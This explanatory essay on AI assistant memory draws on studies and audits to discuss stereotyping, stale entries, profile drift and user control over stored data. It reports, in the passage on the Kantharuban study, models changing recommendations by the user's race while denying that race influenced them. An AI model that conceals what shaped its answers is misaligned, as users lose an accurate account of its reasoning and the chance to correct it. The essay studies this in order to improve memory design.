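For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven models about 120,000 artificial requests for advice on which American university to attend or which neighbourhood of New York, Los Angeles or Chicago to live in. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others hinted at it through dialect or a detail associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The rest contained no cue about race.

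For each answer, the researchers calculated the average share of residents in the recommended places who belonged to the user's racial group. They also asked the model whether race had influenced its recommendations. The next table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users.

| Model | No cue in the request | Cue, but the model did not acknowledge using race | Cue, and the model acknowledged using race |
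|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |

Recommendations shifted most when the response acknowledged using the user's race, usually after the user had stated it. The shifts in the middle column are more troubling because they came without an acknowledgement, although they were only three to seven percentage points. When users only hinted at their race, responses acknowledged using it at most 7.7% of the time. But GPT-4o Mini's unacknowledged shift in university recommendations for Black users was only 0.01 points. Dialect alone also had little effect, while interests and organisations associated with a race had a consistent one.

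Users may want some of this tailoring. A Black student who states her race, for example, may hope to hear about historically Black universities. Ignoring race also disadvantages users who aren't white, because the recommendations given without any cue closely matched those for white users. Everyone else had to reveal more to get advice that suited them equally well. But a student who mentions volunteering as experience hasn't asked for a neighbourhood chosen by race. It is serious for software to assume she wants one in American cities where banks and landlords once kept Black families out of whole districts.

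In these tests, the cue and the request were in the same message. If a profile stored the cue, it could affect requests made years later. Kantharuban and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's memory selects which details about identity to save, unless the user reviews them by hand. An accurate entry such as "Volunteers with a Black community organisation" may be useful for a job application. But if the assistant also reads it before recommending somewhere to live, the entry could have the same effect as the cues in the tests. Using the entry only for requests about work and volunteering would reduce that risk.

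### Life stories retold

A profile is a summary of what someone has said, so the most relevant evidence comes from summaries of real people's words. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used 154 interviews in which Black and white American men and women described their lives as chapters of a book. This part of each interview averaged about 3,500 words.

Three small open models summarised every story and listed the person's core values. Each model did this five times from the interview alone and five times with an added sentence giving the person's race and gender. The story was identical in both versions, so any consistent difference came from the added sentence.

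With that sentence, one Llama model identified "hard work" more often in white men's stories and less often in white women's. Another identified "perseverance" less often in Black women's stories. All three models identified self-awareness or personal growth less often in Black men's stories. Subbiah and colleagues note that many of the differences were small, though statistically significant.

Psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and checked the summaries written without the added sentence. They found racial stereotypes in 8% to 21% of their ratings of Black people's summaries, depending on the model, and none in white people's. Gender stereotypes were more common in summaries of men (25% to 33%) than of women (8% to 12%). When a Black interviewee described growing up with few positive encounters with white people, one model summarised this as "hatred for white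 people". Eight interviews are too few for precise rates, and the raters gave the same score only 58% of the time. But these cases show that hiding a person's group does not remove stereotypes from a summary, because the interview still contains cues to the group.

A memory system should withhold the user's race and gender from the model that writes the profile, unless an entry depends on them. This is easy when they are stored in a separate field. The system should also keep the user's own words for anything about character or attitudes, since changing "few positive encounters" to "hatred" would lead to very different answers later.

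### The case for storing a likely guess

Not every assumption drawn from a group is inaccurate. Women have made up close to nine in ten registered nurses in the United States in recent years. Someone could therefore argue for adding Maya's sex to her profile as follows:

1. About 88% of nurses are women.
2. Maya is a nurse, and the assistant knows nothing else that bears on her sex.
3. Therefore, Maya is probably a woman.
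4. An assistant may store anything that is probably true and could improve its answers.
5. A user's sex could improve some answers, such as those about health.
6. Therefore, the assistant may store "is a woman".

The argument is somewhat convincing. In the email study by Shaikh and colleagues, people rated only 76% of the software's statements about them accurate, so a guess with an 88% chance of being true would be more reliable than the average statement.

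The philosophers David Enoch and Levi Spectre question the move from a group to one of its members. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, discuss a party where almost all the guests are white and almost all the staff are not. A guest sees a non-white person and assumes that he is a waiter. Applied to nurses, their analysis has four steps:

1. Almost all nurses are women.
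2. An arbitrarily chosen nurse is unlikely to be a man.
3. This nurse is unlikely to be a man.
4. This nurse is a woman.

The third step requires this nurse to be typical of the group, and the lack of any sign that she is unusual does not prove that she is. Rich wrote Grundy's stereotype for men with all American men in mind, but the men who used Grundy were mostly intellectuals, and the stereotype had to be adjusted because they liked slower books. Nurses who use an AI assistant may likewise differ from nurses in general. The third step still seems acceptable as a rough guess about a nurse, but the fourth does not, because it discards the uncertainty and the profile would contain only "is a woman."

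### A default used once and an entry kept for years

Suppose 100 nurses use an assistant, and 88 of them are women. If the assistant assumes that all of them are women, it misdescribes the other 12.

Suppose an assistant assumes that every user in a group is a woman, but 12 of them are men. If it makes this assumption once, to choose a pronoun in a short biography, it gives 12 wrong answers, and each man sees "she" and corrects it. If it stores the assumption, and the user's sex affects 30 answers per person over three years (an invented figure), the 12 men receive 360 wrong answers in total.

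The 88 women also receive 2,640 answers based on a correct entry, so persistence multiplies the benefits as well as the harm. A stored guess is worse than a fresh one because it can remain in use after the user has contradicted it. Suppose nine of the 12 men say something that shows the guess is wrong after their first ten affected answers. An assistant that guesses afresh each time, using everything the user has said, would then be right about those nine. It would give 12 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 180 wrong answers, half as many as with the stored entry. To do equally well, a system with the entry would have to notice the contradiction and delete the entry. In the memory pilot by Sun and colleagues, no model withdrew an inference because of a contradiction.

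Grundy could have handled this better because its profile would have included a rating and the justification "nurse". After a correction, the system could have found the assumption and weakened it.

Under the rule for guesses, with p = 0.88, the entry is worth storing only if the harm of a false entry is less than about seven times the benefit of a true one. The benefit is tiny, because an assistant writing in English addresses the user as "you" and seldom needs to know their sex. The harm could be considerable. The normal range for creatinine, which a common kidney blood test measures, is higher for men, so an assistant using the women's range might tell a male nurse that his healthy result was a cause for concern. A letter of recommendation that calls him "she" could reach an employer before he notices.

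Even a correct entry can do harm. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it took to be men than to those it took to be women. Being a typical nurse doesn't protect Maya either, since Sun and colleagues found more over-inference about people who fit the expectations of their occupation than about those who defy them.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

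Some philosophers argue that a belief can wrong the person it is about, even if it is well supported and nobody acts on it. They call this doxastic wronging, from the Greek word for belief.

Rima Basu's *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* gives the best-known example. A waiter called Spencer believes that a Black diner will tip badly, and cites studies showing that Black diners tip less on average. He feels no hostility and claims only to follow the evidence. Basu argues that he still wrongs the diner, because a belief can be racist even when it matches the evidence if that evidence is a product of injustice.

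Basu thinks that what Spencer believes could be morally wrong, not only what Spencer does. In another of her examples, a security guard believes that a customer has stolen the handbag she is carrying, but lets her pass because he dislikes his employer. He treats her exactly as he would if he thought she was innocent. Most people would still mind being thought a thief, and Basu takes this as a sign that the belief itself wrongs the customer. *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (Basu 2020) connects this idea to the part beliefs play in our relationships.

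Her claim faces several objections:

- People can't choose their beliefs, so they can't have a duty not to hold them. Basu replies that philosophers dispute both halves of this objection, and that the intuition about Spencer is stronger than the principle behind it.
- Such beliefs are already irrational. In Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), a podcast episode about her work, Gardiner argues that racist beliefs rest on poor evidence or mistakes in statistical reasoning, so no moral rule is needed to condemn them.
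- Moral reasons seem irrelevant to belief. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, who defend the idea, admit the puzzle: whether a belief would hurt someone has no bearing on whether it is true.
- The claim proves too much. Enoch and Spectre imagine a recovering drinker who comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled. His partner stops short of believing that he has relapsed, but her confidence rises from 10% to 80%. He would feel hurt in much the same way. If that also wrongs him, she would have a moral duty to ignore real evidence.

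Enoch and Spectre think the wrong lies in conduct connected to the belief, not in the belief itself. A man's partner may owe him a chance to explain, and a party guest may owe a stranger a second look before deciding that he is a waiter.

Their case of the drinker also bears on confidence scores. If becoming more confident of something about a person offends as much as believing it, changing an entry to "probably a woman (88%)" would make it more accurate without answering Basu's complaint. In Maya's case, the complaint is fairly weak. Basu leaves open which beliefs wrong people, and assuming that a nurse is a woman is much milder than assuming that a customer is a thief. The complaint would be stronger against entries such as "probably can't afford it" or "may have a criminal record", if a system inferred them from someone's race or address.

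A company can design a profile without settling this debate. Writing an entry, keeping it and giving it to a model are actions the company controls, so the first objection to Basu doesn't apply. Enoch and Spectre deny that beliefs wrong anyone, but they accept duties to gather evidence and to hear a person out. An assistant can usually fulfill both duties by asking the user a question.

### What to store about Maya's job

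The denial test distinguishes what Maya's job implies from what people only associate with it. "I'm a nurse, but I have no medical training" makes no sense, while "I'm a nurse, but I'm a man" and "I work nights, but I sleep well" are ordinary statements. The assistant can therefore assume that she knows basic medical terms and is often awake at three in the morning. Even the assumption about medical terms has limits, as her remark about creatine shows.

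The assistant should store "is a nurse and works night shifts", marked as stated by the user, with the date and a link to her message. The entry is useful for questions about work, sleep, meals and appointments. It should not affect recommendations about where she might live or what she can afford.

The profile should leave out Maya's sex unless she states it and wants it stored. It is easy to record a guess by accident when using a pronoun. For example, a note about the creatine conversation that ends "She did not respond" includes the guess, and "Did not respond" avoids it. If Maya asks about a kidney test result, the assistant should ask which range applies to her before interpreting the number.

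## What shortening leaves out and what time makes false

Maya's seventh remark is that she flies to Lisbon in July. This is a stated fact that concerns nobody else and reveals little about her. If she says it in May, the entry will be out of date by September, and an assistant that still has it may suggest packing tips for a trip that is over. Until then, the entry takes up space that the profile could use for something else.

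A profile can mislead even if every entry was true and well sourced when it was written, because the profile has to leave things out to stay short and the user's life changes afterward.

### What the best short profile would be

Suppose a profile can contain at most L words. Let H be the user's whole history, P a possible profile, and q a question the user might ask later. The extra loss from giving the assistant P instead of H is:

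extra loss(P) = Σ p(q) × [loss(q, P) − loss(q, H)]

Here p(q) is the probability of each question, and loss(q, P) measures how bad the answer is when the assistant has only the profile. The best profile of at most L words is the one with the smallest extra loss compared with the full history. The extra loss can be negative, since a short profile sometimes works better than the full history, as it did for GPT-5.5's personalised answers in *PersonaMem-v3*.

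No one can calculate the best profile exactly, because it depends on questions the user hasn't asked yet. Suppose a user's conversations are 70% about work, 20% about running and 10% about poetry, and the profile has room for one more entry, either "programs in Python" or "had knee surgery in March". Over the next 100 questions, the Python entry would improve 30 answers by one point each, and the surgery entry would improve five answers by ten points each. The surgery entry is worth 50 points and the Python entry only 30, although the user talks about work far more than running. But if the user switches from running to chess and never asks those five questions, the surgery entry is worth nothing.

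The software has to predict future questions from past ones, and a long history can be a poor guide. Lin et al. (2024) describe a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers, moved on to historical novels, and has mainly read science fiction for the past two years. If she read at a steady pace, a profile that weighted all ten years equally would give 70% of its space to thrillers, which she no longer reads.

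### Merging unrelated interests

Pinterest users save images called pins. Its recommender represents each pin as an embedding, so that similar pins are close together. A simple way to represent a user is to average the embeddings of their saved pins, but the result can match none of their interests. *PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes painting, shoes and science fiction. The average of three pins on those subjects fell in a region best described as "energy boosting breakfast".

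Their system, which Pinterest put into use, keeps the interests apart:

1. It takes the pins a user saved or clicked in the past 90 days and groups similar ones. Light users get three to five groups and heavy users 75 to 100.
2. It represents each group by its most central pin, called the medoid.
3. It scores each group by how many pins it contains and how recent they are, then bases recommendations on up to three groups at a time, favouring those with high scores.

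Pal and colleagues looked at the pins users later saved or clicked and measured how many closely resembled a recommendation. A time-weighted average did 28% better than using only the user's latest pin, and the new system did 110% better. With one group instead of three, the new system's gain was only 33%, so most of the improvement came from using several interests at once. In a live experiment against the average, the new system increased saves and clicks by 4% on the home page and 20% in shopping recommendations. These measures of behaviour have the weaknesses that Ekstrand and Willemsen describe, but the comparison with the average is still useful.

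A written profile has an advantage here because a sentence can name several interests without averaging them. But generalising can cause a similar problem. "Has creative and active hobbies" covers both poetry and running, but an assistant could not choose a poem or plan a training run from it. "Runs and writes poetry" is much more useful and one word shorter.

Because the medoid is a pin the user chose, it cannot represent a subject they never looked at. A written profile could have an equivalent safeguard if it represented each interest by one of the user's own sentences.

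### Minor interests crowded out

Keeping interests separate doesn't guarantee that the smaller ones will get any space. *Calibrated recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. If a recommendation counts as correct when its genre matches the next film the user watches, a list of only romance films is correct 70% of the time. A list with 70% romance and 30% action is correct 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A system that maximises accuracy therefore drops action films.

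Steck proposes that the list should reflect the user's interests in proportion, which he calls calibration. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) sets out his measure of how far a list falls short:

score = Σ p(g) × ln(p(g) ÷ q̃(g)), where q̃(g) = (1 − α) × q(g) + α × p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of genre g in the user's history and q(g) is its share of the list. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and higher scores are worse. The small number α, usually 0.01, prevents division by zero when the list leaves out a genre.

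Steck designed the measure for films, so applying it to profiles is only an illustration. For the user who talks about work, running and poetry, a profile that covers only work scores:

0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.997) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.002) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 1.13

The next table compares four ways of dividing the profile.

| Work | Running | Poetry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.13 |
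| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0 |

Including a little of everything matters far more than getting the proportions right. The order of the scores matters more than their exact values, which depend on α. With α at 0.001, for example, the work-only profile would score 1.82.

But proportional space is not always best. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) analyses the same film example and finds that the best list depends on how the viewer will use it. If the viewer could watch everything on the list, each romance film would be worth more than each action film, so the list should contain only romance. If they will watch just one film, a second romance film helps only if it is better than the first. Under the paper's assumptions about quality, the first film in a genre is worth its full share, the second half as much,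 the third a third as much, and so on, so the best list of ten has seven romance films and three action films.

The value of a profile entry can depend on what else is stored. A tenth detail about someone's work probably adds less than a first detail about their poetry. But in OpenAI's underwater photography example, the assistant needed the camera, the housing and the flashes together, and half the list would have been nearly useless. How often a topic comes up also doesn't show how much is at stake. A peanut allergy might come up in one conversation out of a thousand and still deserve a permanent place.

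A sensible way to shorten a profile would be to first reserve space for constraints that could cause harm if left out, then give every continuing interest at least one specific entry, and then add detail about the main interests.

### Summaries written from summaries

Some memory systems write each new profile from the previous one and the latest conversation. If one version drops a detail, the next cannot restore it, because the earlier conversation is no longer in the model's input. Even a single summary can omit the assistant's correction or record a mood as a trait, and the next version is then based on the altered text. This gradual departure from what the user said is called drift.

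Small losses add up quickly when a profile is rewritten often. If each rewrite preserves a detail with probability r, the probability that it survives n rewrites is rⁿ. With r at 98% and one rewrite a day, the detail has a 55% chance of surviving for 30 days and a 16% chance of surviving for 90. Real rewrites are not independent, because a model that rates a detail as important one day will probably do so again the next, so the lost details are likely to be mainly those that look minor, such as the poetry.

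There is little experimental evidence on how fast profiles drift. Sun and colleagues measured part of this drift in a memory pilot where models updated their own lists of inferences over eight rounds. Nine of the 12 models added inferences at a nearly constant rate, mostly between 5 and 15 per round. The five whose lists grew fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of their earlier inferences. Two others removed 70% to 82%, despite instructions to preserve them.

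The same procedure can therefore produce a profile that keeps almost every old guess or one that discards most earlier entries. With only two invented users, the pilot can't show which is more common. It also counted additions and removals, which don't show how the surviving entries changed in meaning. A better experiment would compare a profile after 100 rewrites with one written directly from the same conversations.

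### Changes that users never announce

An entry can also become false without anyone rewriting it. Users rarely tell an assistant that a fact is out of date, but they often mention something that implies it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and asks about equipment. Months later, the user mentions a broken leg but says nothing about cycling. When they next ask how to get to work, the assistant should not suggest a bicycle.

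The test contains 400 such cases, all reviewed by human experts. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, as when someone who lives in Seattle mentions setting up the electricity in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one area affects another, as with the leg and the commute. The researchers placed the two remarks in long histories of up to 150,000 tokens, most of which concerned other subjects. They then asked three questions about each case:

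- Is the old fact still true?
- Can the assistant help with something that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for a bicycle the user rides every day?
- Can it help with something that depends on the new fact without mentioning it, such as this week's commute?

Each cell of the table shows two percentages of correct answers, the first for changes to the same fact and the second for changes that affect another area.

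| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Advice depends on the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |

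The first four rows are models that read the history themselves, and the last two are memory systems. GPT-4o-mini read a history with some of the unrelated conversations removed, because the whole history did not fit in its context window. Gemini usually answered that a fact was out of date when asked about it, but in most cases it treated the fact as current when the question assumed it was. This matters because people often build assumptions into their questions.

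The memory systems' scores understate how well they work, because they all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model that scored only 8.7% even when it read the shortened history itself. LightMem doubled that score, while the other four existing systems scored between 5.1% and 8.3%. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.5 correctly answered most of the questions in *PersonaMem-v3* about changed or expired preferences.

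When LightMem was asked directly whether a fact was still true, it retrieved the new remark in 77.5% of cases, but ranked the old one first in 88.2%. Even when it had the new remark, it answered wrongly 56.1% of the time. The problem began when it stored that remark. The old one was among the three most similar entries 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update, so both versions stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current.

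Some of the test's expected answers require a lot of confidence. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. Chao and colleagues take this to mean that the user no longer lives there. But a user on holiday in Arizona could plausibly say "I found a scorpion in my boot, though I still live in Portland", so by the denial test the new location is a guess. Similarly, someone with a broken leg may still want to look after their bicycle. The safest response to an ambiguous remark is to stop relying on the old entry but not replace it.

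The researchers' own prototype, CUPMem, can do this. When a new remark arrives, a model looks for older entries it might affect, including those in related areas, and decides whether to keep each one, mark it as out of date, replace it, or mark the current situation as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0% overall. It rejected outdated assumptions in 78% and 75% of cases, where most systems scored close to zero, but its advice took the new fact into account in only 32% and 43% of cases, well behind Gemini. Marking an old entry as out of date can help the assistant avoid relying on it, but the assistant still has to work out what the new situation requires.

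### OpenAI's results

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's three memory designs on recalling facts, following preferences and staying current. According to The Decoder, recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026, and Chaudhary's *How OpenAI's Dreaming V3 Rewires ChatGPT's Memory from the Ground Up* gives 55.3% for 2025. On questions whose right answer changes over time, the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

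These are large improvements, but the latest design still failed a quarter of the questions about time. OpenAI chose the questions, and the results can't be compared with those from STALE, which is designed to test changes that are hard to notice.

In OpenAI's example of a stale memory, a user once asked ChatGPT about dinner in Singapore. Back home in California, the user asks for takeaway food that is still open, and the old memory leads ChatGPT to recommend places in Singapore. The new system updates its memories as time passes, so it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

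That rewrite solves the takeaway problem but can introduce an error. The user may have cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, so the new sentence is a guess unless they have mentioned being there. "Planned to visit Singapore in July 2026" would stay true whether or not they went.

### Dates and expiry

The simplest remedy is to date every entry and set a rule for each kind of entry that says when the assistant should stop treating it as current. The software has to convert relative dates to calendar dates when it writes the entry, because "next Saturday" will refer to a different day a month later.

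| Kind of entry | Example | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | "flies to Lisbon in July 2026" | When the event should be over |
| Temporary situation | "is preparing for a job interview" | After a few weeks, unless the user mentions it again |
| Interest | "runs and writes poetry" | Gradually, if the user stops mentioning it |
| Lasting circumstance | "is a nurse and works night shifts" | No fixed date, but the assistant checks after about a year or when a remark casts doubt on it |
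| Constraint that prevents harm | "is allergic to peanuts" | Only when the user says so |

These periods are judgements, since no study has tested them on assistant profiles. They are based on comparing the harm of forgetting too early with the harm of remembering too long. If the assistant forgets a job interview, the user has to mention it again, but if it forgets an allergy, the user could become seriously ill.

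Pal and colleagues offer some evidence on gradual expiry. Their system weights each saved pin by e^(−λt), where t is the pin's age. Compared with recommendations based on the latest pin alone, its recommendations were 97% better with no fading (λ = 0), 110% better with λ = 0.01, and 94% better with λ = 0.1. If age is measured in days, λ = 0.01 halves a pin's weight about every 69 days, and λ = 0.1 halves it about every week.

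This kind of fading suits interests but would be wrong for the other rows. A year after a user mentioned an allergy, the entry would keep less than 3% of its weight. A trip in July would still have considerable weight in August, when it should have none.

### Rewriting from the original conversations

Expiry dates do not prevent drift. To prevent it, the software has to return to the original conversations when it rewrites the profile, so that an error in one version isn't carried into the next. Similarly, Pinterest's system rebuilds each user's groups every day from 90 days of saved and clicked pins, and makes quick adjustments during the day from the latest 20. The next full rebuild resolves any inconsistencies.

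An assistant could likewise add notes during a conversation and rebuild the profile from the chats once a week. Rebuilding takes more computing than editing a short text, although the amount needed is falling. OpenAI says it cut the computing needed to run its background process for free users to about a fifth. The company would also have to keep the original chats, and if the rebuild used only a fixed window, such as the last 90 days, it would lose an allergy mentioned last year unless the software stored it separately.

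Rebuilding the profile doesn't fix an error if the model misinterprets the same remark every time. It also brings back entries the user has removed, unless the software keeps a record of which entries to leave out.

### Several small profiles, or none

If the profile is divided by subject, smaller interests such as the user's poetry don't have to compete with work for space, and the assistant can read only the file it needs. Claude's topic files follow this approach.

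However, separate files make the changes in STALE harder to handle. If the software records a broken leg under health and the cycling under travel, the assistant may read only the travel file when the user asks about commuting. The software therefore has to check related files whenever it adds something important, as CUPMem does.

The remaining option is to search the old conversations instead of keeping a summary. This avoids drift and preserves details that no one expected to need. But search returns what resembles the question, so a question about commuting ranks the cycling above the broken leg. LightMem's results show that even when a search finds both facts, the model may follow the older one.

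The remedies work best together. The profile should be a short set of dated entries, arranged by subject and rebuilt regularly from the original chats. Search can supply the details the profile leaves out. When a new fact conflicts with a stored one, the assistant should decide right then which is current, because models often fail to do this while answering a question.

### Maya's trip, before and after

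Maya's trip is useful to remember for a few weeks because she is likely to ask about flights, hotels or swapping shifts. The assistant should store the trip with the year, the date of her remark and an expiry date.

| Time | Entry | How the assistant uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | "Flies to Lisbon in July 2026", said in May | For travel questions and plans that involve July |
| During July | The same entry | It asks whether she is in Lisbon if the answer depends on where she is |
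| From 1 August | None | It searches the old chats if she mentions the trip |

In July, the profile gives only the month of her flight. If she asks for a pharmacy open late, the assistant would repeat ChatGPT's mistake with Singapore by assuming she is in Lisbon. If she gives exact dates, the software should add them to the profile and move the expiry date to the day after her return.

She might fly on 30 July and still be in Lisbon in August. The entry would then expire too early, but she can tell the assistant in a few words where she is. Rewriting the entry as "went to Lisbon in July 2026" would help little, and it would be a guess unless she had talked about being there. If she says in August that she loved the small guesthouse and wants the same kind of place next time, the assistant should store that preference as a separate entry.

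The plan could also change before July. Suppose Maya mentions in June that the hospital has put her on nights for all of July. She hasn't said the trip is cancelled, and she may have swapped a week with a colleague. The assistant should mark the trip as uncertain and ask about it when she next needs help with her July plans.

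## Whether users should see and correct the profile

Suppose an assistant wrongly stores "has a child" in Maya's profile because she asked for a dinosaur book. Maya could correct the entry in seconds, but only if she knows it exists. Even after she corrects it, the assistant might draw the same conclusion again from the same chat.

Users can have four kinds of control over a profile: seeing it, seeing which entries shaped an answer, correcting an entry, and erasing an entry along with its sources. OpenAI describes ChatGPT controls for all four, though not every account has all of them.

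| What the user wants to do | Control in ChatGPT | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| See the profile | The memory summary | It may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary |
| See which entries shaped an answer | "Sources", shown below some answers | It may not show every factor |
| Correct an entry | Typing a correction, or editing the text | The original chat still contains the old version |
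| Erase an entry and its sources | Deleting the entry, then every chat and file that contains the information, and disconnecting any app that does | Deletion takes time to have effect |

The button "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often, but it does none of these four things, and the chat, file or email the information came from remains. That may suit a true but painful fact, such as a separation. It is the wrong choice for a false entry, which could still affect the assistant's advice without being mentioned.

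### Scrutable user models

Long before AI assistants had memory, the computer scientist Judy Kay argued for scrutable user models, which the person described can read, understand and change. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001), she imagines a reader called Jane whose electronic newspaper selects stories for her. To explain why it inferred that Jane likes films about Flipper the dolphin, the software needs both its current estimate of her interest and a record of what produced it, such as her high ratings for similar children's films. Kay's own software kept this record for everything in its user models.

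Her main reason was that people should feel in control. Someone who knows a page has been adapted to them will wonder what other users see and whether they are missing something. She also pointed out that European law already required companies to give people their data in an intelligible form, with any available information about its source.

Reading the profile answers only part of Jane's question. *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency* quotes a 2003 paper in which Kay and her colleagues say that users should be able to examine both the model and "the associated personalisation processes". Maya could read "is a nurse and works night shifts" and still not know whether the assistant suggested a late flight because of that entry.

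Kay and her colleague Czarkowski tried to show users both in Tutor, a web-based teaching program. Students answered questions about themselves, such as whether they wanted to learn the material or revise it, and the program added or removed passages accordingly. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that 113 students registered for a field trial. Of these, 29% explored how the program adapted to them, and 27% of that group, or about nine students, checked what it had included or left out. The paper calls the trial apparently quite successful, but more than nine in ten of the registered students never checked.

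A later version put a link, "How was this page adapted to you?", at the bottom of each adapted page. The link opened an explanation that showed added passages in green and omitted ones in red. Of the five people who tested it, three needed help to find the link, one found it alone, and a browser fault opened the explanation automatically for the fifth. Those who reached the explanation generally understood it. Five people are too few to show how common the difficulty is, but it arose even in the third version of a program designed around scrutability, with a profile that contained only the user's own answers to a few questions.

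One participant missed the link and worked out the adaptation by changing an answer in the profile and comparing the two pages. This showed what the program had added but not what it had left out. An assistant could make the comparison easier by offering a button to rerun a question without a particular entry. Language models often word an answer differently each time, so a small difference would prove little. But if the late flight kept disappearing when the assistant ignored Maya's job, she would have a good idea of what that entry does.

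### What five assistants stored and what they showed

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, compared what assistants store with what they show. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app, using free accounts in June and July 2026. The main part of the audit had four steps:

1. They invented two people with 83 attributes each, from diet to criminal record, and gave them unusual details that an assistant would be unlikely to guess.
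2. Each invented person had about 13 conversations with each assistant on everyday tasks, such as writing emails, and never asked it to remember anything.
3. The researchers deleted the chats but left the memory in place.
4. They read the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about each attribute separately.

The table shows the percentage of the 83 attributes that each method revealed at least once. The last column combines all three methods.

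| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% | 59% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% | 34% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% | 31% |

On average, asking specific questions revealed 42% of the attributes and the memory page showed 21%, so users who relied on the page saw only half as many. Jarin and colleagues describe the page as showing around 20% less, but the difference is about 20 percentage points.

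Gemini and Copilot showed none of the attributes on a memory page, though Gemini's result may be out of date because Google has since added its summary page. Claude's page showed 21 attributes, as many as specific questions revealed, but it was still incomplete, since the three methods together found 26. Claude stored the fewest attributes overall but kept all the financial ones. ChatGPT stored 91% of the health attributes.

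In the audit, asking ChatGPT what it remembers, as OpenAI suggests, was a poor substitute for a page showing the complete profile. This general question revealed 26 attributes, compared with 59 when the researchers asked about each one. Users can ask about a specific attribute only if they already suspect the assistant has stored it. Maya, for example, would be unlikely to ask whether it thinks she has a child.

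The invented people disclosed far more in 13 conversations than most users would, including bank details and passport numbers, so the percentages don't show how much a typical profile contains. The gap between the columns is more informative, because all the methods were used on the same accounts. Some of the gap may have come from remnants of the deleted chats rather than a hidden part of the profile, but either way users would have the same problem finding out what the assistant can still use.

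### What remained after deletion

The researchers then also deleted the memory, following each company's instructions as far as the available controls allowed. They waited 48 hours and asked the specific questions again. This table counts every answer, not just whether an attribute appeared at least once, so the percentages are lower than those given earlier. Replika's figure before deletion is calculated from the average for all five.

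| Assistant | Answers revealing the attribute, chats deleted | Answers revealing the attribute, chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Deletion worked almost completely for Gemini and Claude on this measure, though other kinds of question still revealed a little of the deleted information. It made almost no difference for Copilot, and ChatGPT still revealed an invented person's bowel disease, drug use and estrangement from a parent. These details are so specific that they are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

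Some of this information may have disappeared later. OpenAI warns that deletions take time. When a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI allows up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT remembered from them. Copilot's results varied greatly between the audit's sets of accounts, which suggests that deletion worked only some of the time. The audit therefore shows that users can't count on deletion within two days, but it doesn't show that companies keep the information permanently.

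Even a two-day delay in deletion can matter if a user shares an account or is about to let a colleague use it. An assistant should stop using a deleted entry immediately, even if the company needs longer to remove every copy. It should also tell the user when the removal will be complete.

### What people do when they can see a profile

Advertising companies have shown people their profiles for much longer than assistants have. In 2018, the Pew Research Center surveyed 963 American adults who used Facebook and directed them to a page listing the interests Facebook had assigned to them. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019) reports that 74% had not known the list existed. After reading it, 59% said it was accurate, 27% said it was not, and 51% were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it.

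Of the people who found their list inaccurate, 78% were uncomfortable with it, but so were 48% of those who found it accurate. So correcting every error would not satisfy everyone, and some people would rather have no list at all.

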